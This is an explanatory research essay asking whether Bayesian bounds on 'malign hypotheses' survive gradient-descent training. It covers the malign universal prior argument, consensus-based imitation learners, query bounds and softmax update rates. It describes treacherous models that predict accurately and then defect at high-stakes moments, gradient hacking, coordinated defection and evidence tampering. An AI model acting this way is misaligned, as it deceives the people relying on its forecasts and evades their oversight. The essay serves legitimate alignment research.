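# Whether Bayesian limits on the influence of malign hypotheses apply to networks trained by gradient descent

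## The argument and the question

A Bayesian learner makes forecasts using many hypotheses, each of which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the past ones. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions, called a mixture. After each observation, it shifts weight to the hypotheses that gave that observation a high probability and away from the rest.

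Some AI safety researchers worry about malign hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that predict well for a time and then make false predictions that serve some other end. (*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) uses the phrase more broadly, for any hypothesis with catastrophic output.) Bayesian updating seems to limit their influence, because a hypothesis that predicts falsely loses the weight that gave it influence. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which stores one set of numbers and keeps no explicit list of hypotheses. It is far from obvious how much of the Bayesian limit applies to such systems.

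### A learner with three hypotheses

Suppose a town wants a daily probability of rain, and its learner has three hypotheses. Coin gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day. Accurate gives it 0.9 every day. Malign gives it 0.9 for ten days and 0.01 on day eleven. The learner starts with weights of 0.50 on Coin, 0.40 on Accurate and 0.10 on Malign, and it rains every day.

After each day, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. On day one the products are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09. Their sum, 0.70, is the probability the mixture gave to rain that day, and dividing each product by it gives the new weights. The starting weights are called prior weights, and the updated weights are called posterior weights.

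| | Coin | Accurate | Malign | Mixture's forecast of rain for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After day 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| After day 5 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| After day 10 | 0.003 | 0.798 | 0.199 | 0.72 |
| After day 11 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.90 |

For ten days Malign predicts exactly as well as Accurate, so the ratio of their weights stays at one to four while both gain weight and Coin loses it. On day eleven Malign's false forecast lowers the mixture's probability of rain from about 0.90 to 0.72. It rains, and Malign's share of the total weight falls from a fifth to about a third of one percent.

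Log loss puts the same calculation on an additive scale. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Coin's loss is 1 bit a day, Accurate's is about 0.15 bits, and Malign's is 6.6 bits on the day of its false forecast. A posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight times 2 raised to minus the total log loss, so each extra bit of loss halves a hypothesis's weight relative to its rivals. On day eleven, Malign's loss is about 6.5 bits greater than Accurate's, which reduces the ratio of Malign's weight to Accurate's by a factor of 90, from 1/4 to 1/360. The ratio stays there if Malign goes back to copying Accurate, and Malign can regain the lost weight only by predicting better than Accurate.

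"Influence budget" means the posterior weight that a hypothesis has gained by predicting well and can lose by predicting falsely. Words like "earn" and "spend" only describe the arithmetic, since Malign is a one-line rule with no plans.

### Where the worry comes from

Suppose the town closes its flood barrier whenever the forecast probability of rain exceeds 0.75. On day eleven the forecast is 0.72, so the barrier stays open, and it rains. The learner corrects itself that evening, but cellars have already flooded. The worry is that a malign hypothesis could gain weight through accurate predictions, then use that weight to skew the forecast with one false prediction when a decision depends on it.

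The debate began with a much stranger version of the argument, which *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, an essay by a sceptic, traces to a 2016 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that Sterkenburg (2026) describes as a Bayesian learner with a "universal prior". Its hypotheses are computer programs of every kind, and a program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. No real computer can fully carry out the procedure.

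*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates the argument with a learner that has to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its first moment and then pick out the person. A third could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours. The universal prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so the third program might be the shortest. Its inhabitants, unlike the rule in the rain example, would have goals. They could work out that learners elsewhere rely on programs like the one they live in, supply accurate predictions until their program gains enough weight, and then alter the output when something important depends on it.

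Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, and so need not start with less weight. The simulated agents arrive at the strategy by reasoning, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length. Xu roughly estimates that a suitable universe would take about 16 bytes to specify, using Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output. Xu widens this to 10 to 1,000 bytes and compares it with the roughly one million bytes of observations that the learner would have absorbed before any important decision. The byte counts are guesses based on other guesses, and they probably deserve less trust than the point about reasoning.

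Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. According to Wyeth, the argument requires a foreign universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early, has computing power to spare, and contains beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes.

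The aliens are not essential to the argument for machine learning. The essential point, which the rain table already shows, is that selection by predictive success cannot distinguish two hypotheses until their predictions differ, and by then one of them may have enough weight to do damage.

### The reply: influence has a price

The rain example shows how a Bayesian mixture limits the harm a malign hypothesis can do. A hypothesis gains influence only by giving high probability to what happens. It loses that influence when it misleads the mixture, because doing so requires giving low probability to what happens. Malign could cause the town to open the barrier once. If it gave rain a probability of 0.01 again on day twelve, the mixture would still forecast a 0.90 chance of rain and the town would close the barrier.

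Prior weight matters just as much. If Malign had started at 0.01 instead of 0.10, with the difference going to Coin, the forecast on day eleven would have been about 0.88 and the false prediction would have changed nothing. Swapping the starting weights of Accurate and Malign would instead lower that forecast to 0.19. Even then, the single false prediction would cut Malign's share of the weight from 80 percent to about 4 percent.

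Much therefore depends on how the prior weights compare, and opinions differ widely. Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented a Bayesian learner that imitates a human and asks the human for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree. In the discussion below the post, one participant would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, an honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Another expected the opposite, since a treacherous model must compute the truth and then also decide when to depart from it. Under a prior that halves with each bit, a 100-bit advantage would give the treacherous model a starting weight about 10^30 times larger. In the rain example, where each blatant false forecast loses 6.5 bits, it could make about fifteen such forecasts before the honest model drew level. The number of false forecasts is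 still limited, but that is little reassurance if each one opens a flood barrier.

Demski doubts that simplicity can settle the matter in the honest model's favour, because nobody knows how to show that malign hypotheses must be more complex than benign ones. Demski also argues that, even with a good prior, low average error is compatible with catastrophe if an adversary chooses where the rare errors fall. Commenters on Wyeth's essay had much the same dispute. One relied on a bound on total prediction error, and another answered that a malign predictor can stay well within such a bound and still choose when to make its errors.

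Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different quantities. The budget limits how far and how often a malign hypothesis can shift the forecast, but not how much harm a single shift can do to the people who act on it. Theorems make the limit on shifts exact for a Bayesian learner, assuming realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight.

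### What gradient descent does instead

All of this assumes a learner that actually multiplies and rescales. In the discussion of Cohen's post, one commenter accepted Bayesian updating as a relevant model of training but thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian updating. A single step of SGD on a very small network shows some of these differences.

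The network forecasts rain from two instrument readings, which today are 1 and 0.5. It has two internal units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the readings by two numbers of its own, adds the products, and passes on the sum (or zero, if the sum is negative). The output stage multiplies what A and B pass on by two further numbers, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 0.5. These six adjustable multipliers are the network's weights. Despite the shared name, they are not weights of hypotheses, and they can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total.

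Suppose A's weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so A passes on 1.0, and B's are 0.2 and 0.6, so B passes on 0.5. The output weights are 0.5 for A and −1.0 for B. A then raises the total by 0.5 and B lowers it by 0.5. These cancel, so the network gives rain a probability of 0.5. It rains, and the log loss is 1 bit.

For each of the six weights, SGD now calculates how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. These six rates form the gradient. SGD then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by its rate multiplied by a step size that the developer chooses. With a step size of 0.1 (and the loss in natural logarithms, as is usual), the output weight for A goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and the one for B from −1.0 to −0.975. The weights inside A rise to 0.625 and 0.8125, and those inside B fall to 0.15 and 0.575. Given the same readings again, the network would give rain a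 probability of about 0.535. SGD then repeats the procedure on the next data. In practice, it averages the rates over a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why it is called "stochastic".

The town's Bayesian learner, by contrast, has a list of hypotheses, and nothing in the network corresponds to that list. B pushed the wrong way today, but B is not a forecaster, because the number it passes on means "less rain" only because of the output weight that follows it. The Bayesian learner also stores a weight for each hypothesis, which records its whole history of success and failure. Basic SGD stores no such record, only the current values of the six weights.

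Bayesian weights sum to one, so any weight Accurate gains must come from other hypotheses. The network has no fixed total of influence, so A's influence can grow while B's stays the same or grows too.

SGD also differs from a Bayesian update in that a Bayesian update does not change the hypotheses. Malign is the same rule at 0.3 percent as it was at 20 percent, whereas SGD changed the inside of B as well as B's connection to the output. When part of a network contributes to an error, SGD may reduce that part's influence or rewrite it so that it errs less, and usually does some of both in the same step.

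None of this shows that the budget argument fails for networks. A large network could still contain many competing predictors that nobody listed, and SGD could shift influence among them in a way that approximates Bayesian updating, even though nobody designed it to. Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* treats fitting a neural network as implicitly using a prior, although a "wrong" one, and Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction to explain modern deep learning. But even if training resembles Bayesian inference overall, it may lack the particular features that the budget argument depends on.

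### Three conditions

For the budget argument to hold inside a network, three things have to be true of it.

1. **Separate hypotheses exist.** The network has to contain parts that each act as a predictor, so that there is something for the influence to belong to and an accurate rival to take it over. One participant in the discussion of Cohen's post suspected otherwise. On that view, searching for a neural network resembles searching for the MAP hypothesis (the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight), and efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. If that one is malign, it controls the entire forecast.

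2. **Influence moves with predictive success at the Bayesian rate.** One false forecast cut Malign's weight by a factor of 90 relative to Accurate's. One wrong push cut B's output weight by 2.5 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since B is no forecaster and the developer sets the step size, but they show that the right direction is not enough. If influence drains away slowly, a malign part of the network could make many false predictions for the price that a Bayesian learner charges for one.

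3. **No hypothesis can shield its influence from the update.** In the Bayesian learner the multiplication happens outside the hypotheses, and nothing that a hypothesis computes can alter it. In a network the same weights that produce the forecast also determine the gradient, so a part of the network might affect how SGD changes it. Gradient hacking is the name for the hypothesised case in which a model, or part of one, steers its own updates toward its own ends. A malign part that could do this would predict falsely and keep its influence.

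## Theory: what posterior weight limits in a Bayesian learner

Take two hypotheses, True and Malign, and suppose that True is the actual source of the observations. The rescaling step in a Bayesian update divides both weights by the same number, so it cancels out of their ratio:

new odds of Malign to True = old odds × (Malign's probability for what happened ÷ True's probability for what happened)

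The log odds fall by the difference between the two hypotheses' log losses, so the odds don't change when the hypotheses make the same prediction, as in the rain example.

Malign can gain by luck, when an outcome occurs to which it gave a higher probability than True did, but its odds relative to True do not rise in expectation, whatever it predicts. An outcome x occurs with probability True(x) and multiplies the odds by Malign(x)/True(x), so the average multiplier is the sum, over all outcomes that True allows, of True(x) × Malign(x)/True(x). True(x) cancels and leaves the sum of Malign's probabilities for those outcomes, which is 1, or less if Malign gives some probability to outcomes that True rules out.

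*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that covers all of True's rivals at once. The sum of every hypothesis's odds relative to True, including True's own odds of 1, equals one divided by True's posterior weight, and this sum cannot rise in expectation either. The paper compares it to a share price from which no investor can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1 in 100 chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it after that rise. So the chance that True's weight ever falls below 1 percent of its prior weight is at most 1 percent, and the same holds for any other fraction.

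The mixture's total error is also limited. Each observation multiplies True's weight by the probability True gave that observation divided by the probability the mixture gave it. The mixture's total excess log loss over True, in bits, therefore equals the number of times True's weight has doubled since the start. Because a weight cannot exceed 1, this excess can never pass the base-2 logarithm of one over True's prior weight. If the prior weight is 2^-20, the limit is 20 bits for any sequence of observations, however long.

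### What 20 bits can buy

Suppose True starts with a weight of 2^-20 and Malign with 2^-10, and ordinary evidence has eliminated every other hypothesis, while True and Malign have always made the same predictions. The odds are still 1,024 to 1 in Malign's favour. True's weight has doubled about ten times, to 1/1,025, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds True's by about 10 bits, half of the 20-bit maximum.

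Malign now assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to an event that True assigns 1/2, and the event happens. This lowers the odds of Malign against True by a factor of 500. The table shows the effect of three such events.

| | Odds of Malign to True beforehand | Mixture's probability for the event | Excess log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First betrayal | 1,024 to 1 | 0.0015 | 8.4 |
| Second betrayal | 2.05 to 1 | 0.165 | 1.6 |
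| Third betrayal | 1 to 244 | 0.498 | 0.006 |

The losses must add up to the remaining 10 bits. But anyone who acted on the first forecast treated an even chance as roughly one in 670, and Malign still had twice True's weight afterwards. The bound limits the total loss in bits, regardless of how much harm a wrong forecast could do.

A false forecast can raise Malign's odds against True. Half the time the event fails to happen, and Malign's odds then nearly double because it gave that outcome 0.999 and True gave it 0.5. (The average multiplier is 1/2 × 1/500 + 1/2 × 1.998, which is 1, as the derivation requires.) Small distortions lower the odds very little. Giving 0.49 where the truth is 0.5 lowers Malign's log odds by about 0.0003 bits on average, so it would take some 35,000 such forecasts to lose 10 bits.

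### Asking before acting

Just before the first betrayal, the learner's two surviving hypotheses disagree sharply. The mixture's forecast hides this disagreement, but the learner could check for it in advance. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) built the imitation learner from Cohen's post around that disagreement. Each of its hypotheses is a possible policy for the demonstrator, the human it imitates, and gives a probability to the demonstrator's next action based on everything that has happened so far. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed a setting that restarts, like a driver who gets a new car after each crash, but this learner's setting never restarts.

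At each step the learner ranks the policies by posterior weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The learner then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it. If the kept policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose. Only the demonstrator's choices update the weights.

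Suppose True and Malign are policies for someone who operates a gate. True assigns probability 1/2 each to opening and closing, while Malign assigns 0.001 to opening and 0.999 to closing. A learner that followed the mixture would close the gate almost every time. The consensus rule uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so the learner opens the gate with probability 0.001, closes it with probability 0.5, and queries the operator with the remaining probability of 0.499. The rule only requires True to be among the kept policies, which here means an α below about 0.00098.

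Malign still raises the probability that the gate closes from 0.5 to 0.75, counting the times when the demonstrator answers and chooses to close it. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen said that a cornered treacherous model's remaining option is to shift probability between actions that the demonstrator might take anyway. But as long as the learner keeps True, no action's probability can more than double in a single step, and an action that the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

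Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each hypothesis assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each of the twelve client-and-feature pairs, which makes 531,441 hypotheses. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of client requests, and no client quit. None of the hypotheses was treacherous, however, so the simulation shows that the learner can perform well while seldom asking for help under ordinary uncertainty, but only the theorems address its behaviour under attack.

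### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's actual policy has some positive prior weight w. Under that assumption, the probability that the learner never discards the true policy is at least 1 − α/w. If w is 2^-20 and α is 2^-30, that probability is at least 99.9 percent.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way around this in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Deceptive models could copy the true model perfectly until the learner stopped consulting it, then all defect together. Cohen answered that the true model's weight prevents this if α is low enough. By the odds formula, copying leaves the odds between the deceptive models and the true model unchanged, so it cannot make the learner stop consulting the true model.

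If α is too high, the learner may exclude the true policy from the start. Another commenter imagined 10^10 equally weighted policies and an α of 10^-4. The learner would keep only 10^4 of them, probably not including the true one. If all the false policies agreed on an action that killed the demonstrator, the learner would see no disagreement and would take that action. Its later requests for help would go unanswered, and it would eventually settle on the policy of a demonstrator who had always intended to stop. An α of 10^-11 would have kept every policy and prevented this. Choosing α therefore requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance for making one.

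Their theorem on queries takes the learner's probability of asking at each step, cubes it, and adds up the cubes over an unlimited future. The expected total is at most

(number of possible actions) × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

Because the total is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, though it may never stop altogether. In the travel agency simulation, with α at 10^-14, the upper bound on the total is about 2 × 10^50, while the learner asked 487 times.

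The theorem most relevant to safety is about events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If such an event has probability p under the demonstrator, the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays on the kept list. The bound goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³. With the travel agency's numbers, it drops below 1 only when p is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10^19), so it gives no useful numerical assurance. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and do not know whether a better proof could improve it.

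### How many questions the learner must ask

No improvement in the proof could eliminate all of these queries to the human, as Christiano showed with a counterexample in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose N equally weighted hypotheses predict a deterministic human, and only one is true. The learner faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true hypothesis predicts a different one. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis is the only one that predicts incorrectly. The learner sees the same split of N − 1 to one on every decision, so it has to ask the human every time. Cohen noted that the cases are not perfectly symmetrical, since earlier answers eliminate some false hypotheses, but accepted the conclusion.

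With N equal to 2^20, the learner makes more than a million queries, while an ordinary mixture's excess loss over the same decisions could not exceed 20 bits. The gap arises because a hypothesis with a millionth of the weight barely changes the mixture's average, but the consensus rule must account for it in case it is the true one.

Christiano thought that the true hypothesis about a human might have a prior weight w below 2^-(10^14), which would make a number of questions proportional to 1/w impossibly large. Cohen replied that the counterexample describes only a late stage of learning. At the start, most hypotheses are wrong in ordinary ways, and a single paragraph of text might eliminate half of those that outweigh the truth. Questions start to eliminate hypotheses one at a time only when all the remaining wrong hypotheses can predict well and err on purpose. From then on, the number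 of questions depends on the weight of the true hypothesis relative to the treacherous ones.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, turned this into a bound in the same discussion. Kosoy's sketch uses two quantities:

- ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses.
- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and the learner discards every hypothesis that starts below it.

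The sketch assumes two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. It also assumes that the learner would be safe if it used any part of the prior that contains no malign hypotheses, and that asking for help is never dangerous in itself. At each step, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that support each action. If one action leads by more than ε, or the other has no support, the learner takes the leading action. Otherwise it asks for help. A lead greater than ε is safe because removing every malign hypothesis could not reverse it.

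Early on, when the surviving weight is much greater than ε, the learner asks a question only when the two sides have nearly equal weight. The answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight, so this can happen only about log(1/ε) times. Once the surviving weight is around ε, each answer might eliminate just one hypothesis. Every hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so no more than about ε/δ of them remain. The total number of questions is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 2^-10 and δ is 2^-20, the first term is 10 and the second is 1,024. In Christiano's counterexample, ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/N, which gives N questions again.

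Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic humans. For humans who act partly at random, treachery can consist of small shifts in probability, and Christiano expected the count to grow to about ε²/δ², or about a million in the same example.

### The dispute over ε/δ

Whether this approach is practical depends on how large ε/δ is. Christiano gave significant probability to 2^100 or more, which would mean more questions than any human could answer. Cohen expected a much more manageable number and offered several reasons.

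One objection was that a large weight does not by itself require many questions. A single malign hypothesis with n times the true one's weight can be exposed with one question, not n. Christiano answered that a large lead in weight implies many hypotheses. If one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding meaningless bits to it produces around 2^100 variants that are all still simpler than the intended model.

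They also disagreed about whether such a lead is likely. Cohen thought it was not, because a treacherous model must compute the truth and something else as well. Christiano replied that the part of the model that computes the truth might have a longer description than the whole model, because a short program can compute a much longer program and then run it.

Kosoy at first argued that a very large ratio would require our universe's laws to be much easier to describe inside a malign simulation than outside one, and that we would then almost certainly be living in the simulation. Kosoy later withdrew this argument. A hypothesis has to both describe a world and locate the learner within it, and assuming that someone is simulating the learner because an important decision is coming up can make the learner considerably easier to locate. Kosoy then suggested a prior that gives every hypothesis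 a generous allowance for locating the learner, which would remove this advantage. Christiano worried that an attacker would find some other gap unless the designers got everything right.

Another argument, about the timing of betrayals, applies only to malign hypotheses that contain something capable of planning. The learner is worst off if these models spread out their betrayals, since each then uses up a separate question. Cohen pointed out that spreading out benefits the treacherous models as a group but not the one that betrays the learner early, so they should cluster at the most important moments, where one answer eliminates many of them. Christiano answered that a model would do badly to choose the same moment as many others. If a billion competent models face a learner that can ask a billion questions, some model should be able to do at least as well as the billionth-best opportunity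 allows. Hubinger added that such models might find ways to coordinate.

Nobody in the exchange could measure any of this, but Kosoy's formula shows what someone would have to measure. It also makes the disagreement much narrower than a general argument about whether simple hypotheses are trustworthy.

### A limit on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same list of kept hypotheses to judge actions that another system proposes. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The true hypothesis probably stays on the list, because it rarely loses much of its prior weight. If it stays, the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true one. The designer chooses an acceptable probability f that this guarantee fails, and sets α below f times the true hypothesis's prior weight. With a prior weight of 2^-20 and f at 1 percent,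 α has to be below about 10^-8. The guarantee covers every step and every proposed action at once.

They also prove a simpler result for independent observations drawn from one fixed distribution. In that setting, the true hypothesis eventually dominates, and the learner can rely on the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This helps little against treachery, because a hypothesis that behaves well until a chosen date is not a fixed distribution.

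Their experiment shows that too much caution reduces reward. A simulated agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden string of ten bits determines which features raise the average reward, so there are 1,024 candidate strings. If a reward goes above a threshold, the agent "dies" and the episode ends. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of death is too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's estimate.

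This result is sobering because the problem was small enough for exact Bayesian updating. None of the 1,024 hypotheses was malign, so we can learn little from the comparison about the case where the highest estimate should beat the average, which is when most of the weight belongs to hypotheses that are wrong in the same direction. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. A designer using this approach would need to know whether gradient descent preserves the limits that the exact posterior provides.

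### When no hypothesis is true

All of these results require a true hypothesis among those the learner considers. Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that this is unrealistic even for imitating one person. Cohen had said that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. Demski replied that an exact copy of a brain would be one of at least 10^100 candidates, even assuming only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each. Without an exact copy, a malign hypothesis might sometimes predict better than the best honest one, and the learner might drop the honest one.

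Without True on the list, a malign hypothesis can regain the weight it loses through false forecasts. Suppose it rains on 90 percent of days. The best honest hypothesis gives rain a probability of 80 percent, and a malign one gives 90 percent until it makes a deliberately false forecast. The malign hypothesis gains about 0.05 bits a day on its honest rival. In 170 days it gains 9 bits, enough to offset the loss from another false forecast as blatant as the ones in the table. It could repeat this every six months forever, whereas with True on the list the malign hypothesis's total influence would be limited to a fixed amount.

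The loss bound still holds in a weaker form: the mixture cannot do much worse than the best hypothesis on the list. But this gives no protection if the best predictor on the list is malign. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many settings. They suggest that an imitator might still be safe if its closest approximation to the demonstrator rarely does anything terrible, but they have not proved this.

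### When the learner asks, and for how long

Demski's most serious objection to the consensus rule in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* applies even if the true hypothesis is on the list. A malign hypothesis cannot force a bad action while a true one dissents, but it can make the learner ask for help by dissenting itself. It might do so when the human is likely to answer badly, or when a self-driving car has to swerve. Kosoy's bound limits how many times this can happen, but not when. The bound also depends on the assumption that asking is harmless, which Kosoy said people "can and should" question. Demski also objects that a deep-learning version of the rule would need many training runs, which are costly and might all fail in the same way.

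In a reply to Demski, Kosoy accepted that the rule trades capability for safety and proposed using it only for a first AI system that would help design the next one, not for driving cars. This avoids emergencies on the road but does not answer Demski's broader point that any request for help affects the world, and that a malign hypothesis needs only one moment when that effect is disastrous.

Demski also objects that nobody can wait in a safe place until all the malign hypotheses have been exposed, because a short program can count for an extraordinarily long time before it does anything different. The longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping is closely related to the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Convergence to the true hypothesis can take that long. A learner might therefore ask very few questions in total and still need a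 human on call indefinitely, because its most important question could come at any time.

### Hypotheses that change what happens

The derivation at the start treated hypotheses as forecasts of events that they do not affect. Demski has also considered the case where they can affect those events. Suppose the town's learner lets each hypothesis print diagnostic notes, and officials pay most attention to those from the hypotheses with the most weight. One hypothesis could print advice that makes the rain gauge more reliable. Every hypothesis would then predict better, and the ratios between their weights would stay about the same. Another could print a note that leads someone to run a sprinkler beside the gauge on dry days. If it gives a wet gauge a probability of 0.9 and its rivals give 0.1, a wet reading multiplies its odds against each of them by nine.

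Bayesian updating shifts weight towards hypotheses that predict better than their rivals, so in this setting it favours hypotheses that make the world unpredictable to their rivals. This doesn't require any hypothesis to have goals, because those that happen to have such effects gain weight, and the officials then give them more attention. Demski argues that the notes aren't necessary, since a forecast can change events through the decisions people base on it.

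This is consistent with the mathematics. If True also predicted the sprinkler, the other hypothesis would gain no weight relative to it. But True would then have to predict what rival hypotheses will print and how people will react, which makes realizability much harder to satisfy. In the extreme case, the manipulative hypothesis is the accurate one because it brings about what it predicts. The learner's total loss then stays within its bound, but the bound doesn't protect against the manipulation.

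Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, tampering with evidence. One hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay the same. If someone falsifies the records, the new data fit the second hypothesis, and the first loses weight even though it is correct. A consensus rule can help only before the first falsification, while both hypotheses are still under consideration, and only if the true one counts tampering itself as harm.

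## Theory: what gradient descent does to competing predictors

Suppose a developer rebuilds the town's learner as a network and gives the Bayesian argument its best chance. The network contains a fixed list of predictors that training cannot alter. Each predictor has an adjustable number, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into shares: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides the results by their sum, so the shares are positive and add up to 1. The network forecasts with the average of the predictors' probabilities, each counted by its share, and gradient descent adjusts only the logits. (Mixture-of-experts language models use a similar softmax to choose among their subnetworks.)

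The predictors in this network are separate by design, and none can interfere with its own update. The open question is whether gradient descent shifts influence between them at the same rate as Bayesian updating.

### The gradient step and Bayes' rule

Write w_i for predictor i's share, p_i for the probability it gave to what happened, and m for the mixture's probability, which is the sum of w_i × p_i over all predictors. The loss is −ln m. Raising logit i slightly raises w_i at the rate w_i × (1 − w_i) and lowers every other share w_j at the rate w_i × w_j. Together these changes raise m at the rate w_i × p_i − w_i × m. Dividing by m gives the rate at which the loss falls, so a gradient step is

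change in logit i = learning rate × (w_i × p_i ÷ m − w_i)

The term w_i × p_i ÷ m is the share that Bayes' rule would give the predictor after this observation. Each logit therefore changes by the learning rate (the step size) times the posterior share minus the current share. A logit rises if its predictor did better than the mixture and falls if it did worse.

The direction is right, but the size is not. Here are both rules as changes to the logit:

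- Bayes' rule: ln(p_i ÷ m)
- Gradient step: learning rate × w_i × (p_i ÷ m − 1)

When a predictor does about as well as the mixture, ln(p_i ÷ m) and p_i ÷ m − 1 are nearly equal, but the gradient step still has an extra factor, the predictor's own share. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues derived the same factor for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). They point out that this factor makes an option with a low share very slow to recover.

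Suppose again that the odds of Malign to True start at 2^20, or about a million, but that True now gives each observed outcome twice the probability that Malign gives it. Bayes' rule halves these odds at each step. The gradient step, at a learning rate of 1, subtracts only about 2 from them.

| Odds of True to Malign | Steps under Bayes' rule | Steps under the softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-19 | 1 | about 262,000 |
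| 2^-10 | 10 | about 523,800 |
| 1 (even) | 20 | about 524,300 |

The first doubling takes half of the time. On nearly every step, the mixture trained by gradient descent loses about one bit more than True, so its excess loss is over 500,000 bits by the time the odds are even. The Bayesian mixture's excess loss at even odds is 19 bits, within its 20-bit limit.

Raising the learning rate reduces the number of steps in proportion, so a rate of 100 would take about 5,200 steps. But at that rate, a single observation could reverse the shares completely once they were close to even. Starting with equal shares doesn't solve the problem when there are many predictors, because each of a million predictors would start with only a millionth of the total. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that when the options earn rewards and start with equal shares, the expected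 reward after t steps is at most 5K²/t below the best, where K is the number of options. With a million options, this bound drops below 1 only after five trillion steps, although actual learning may be much faster.

The extra factor slows every predictor with a small share, including a malign one. A malign predictor that starts with a share of one millionth and outpredicts the ordinary ones would take just as long to gain influence. The softmax gradient therefore makes the limit stricter for malign predictors that start far behind and much weaker for those that start far ahead.

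### What one false forecast costs

On day eleven of the rain example, Bayes' rule cut Malign's odds against Accurate from 1:4 to 1:360. If a softmax learner starts that day with the same shares and a learning rate of 1, Malign's logit falls by about 0.20 and Accurate's rises by the same amount. The odds only fall to about 1:6, and Malign keeps 14 percent of the total. Malign would have to make about 180 such forecasts before the learner's odds reached the 1:360 that Bayes' rule reaches after one.

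Under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, Malign could keep the forecast below the flood barrier's threshold of 0.75 on six rainy days in a row, from day eleven to day sixteen, compared with only one rainy day under a Bayesian learner.

The penalty also has an upper limit. A share lies between 0 and 1, so no logit can move by more than the learning rate in one step, and the odds between two predictors can change by at most a factor of e^(2 × learning rate), or about 1.22 at a learning rate of 0.1. Bayes' rule has no such limit. When an event happens, a hypothesis that gave it one chance in a billion loses about 20 bits more than if it had given it one in a thousand, but the softmax gradient is nearly the same in both cases.

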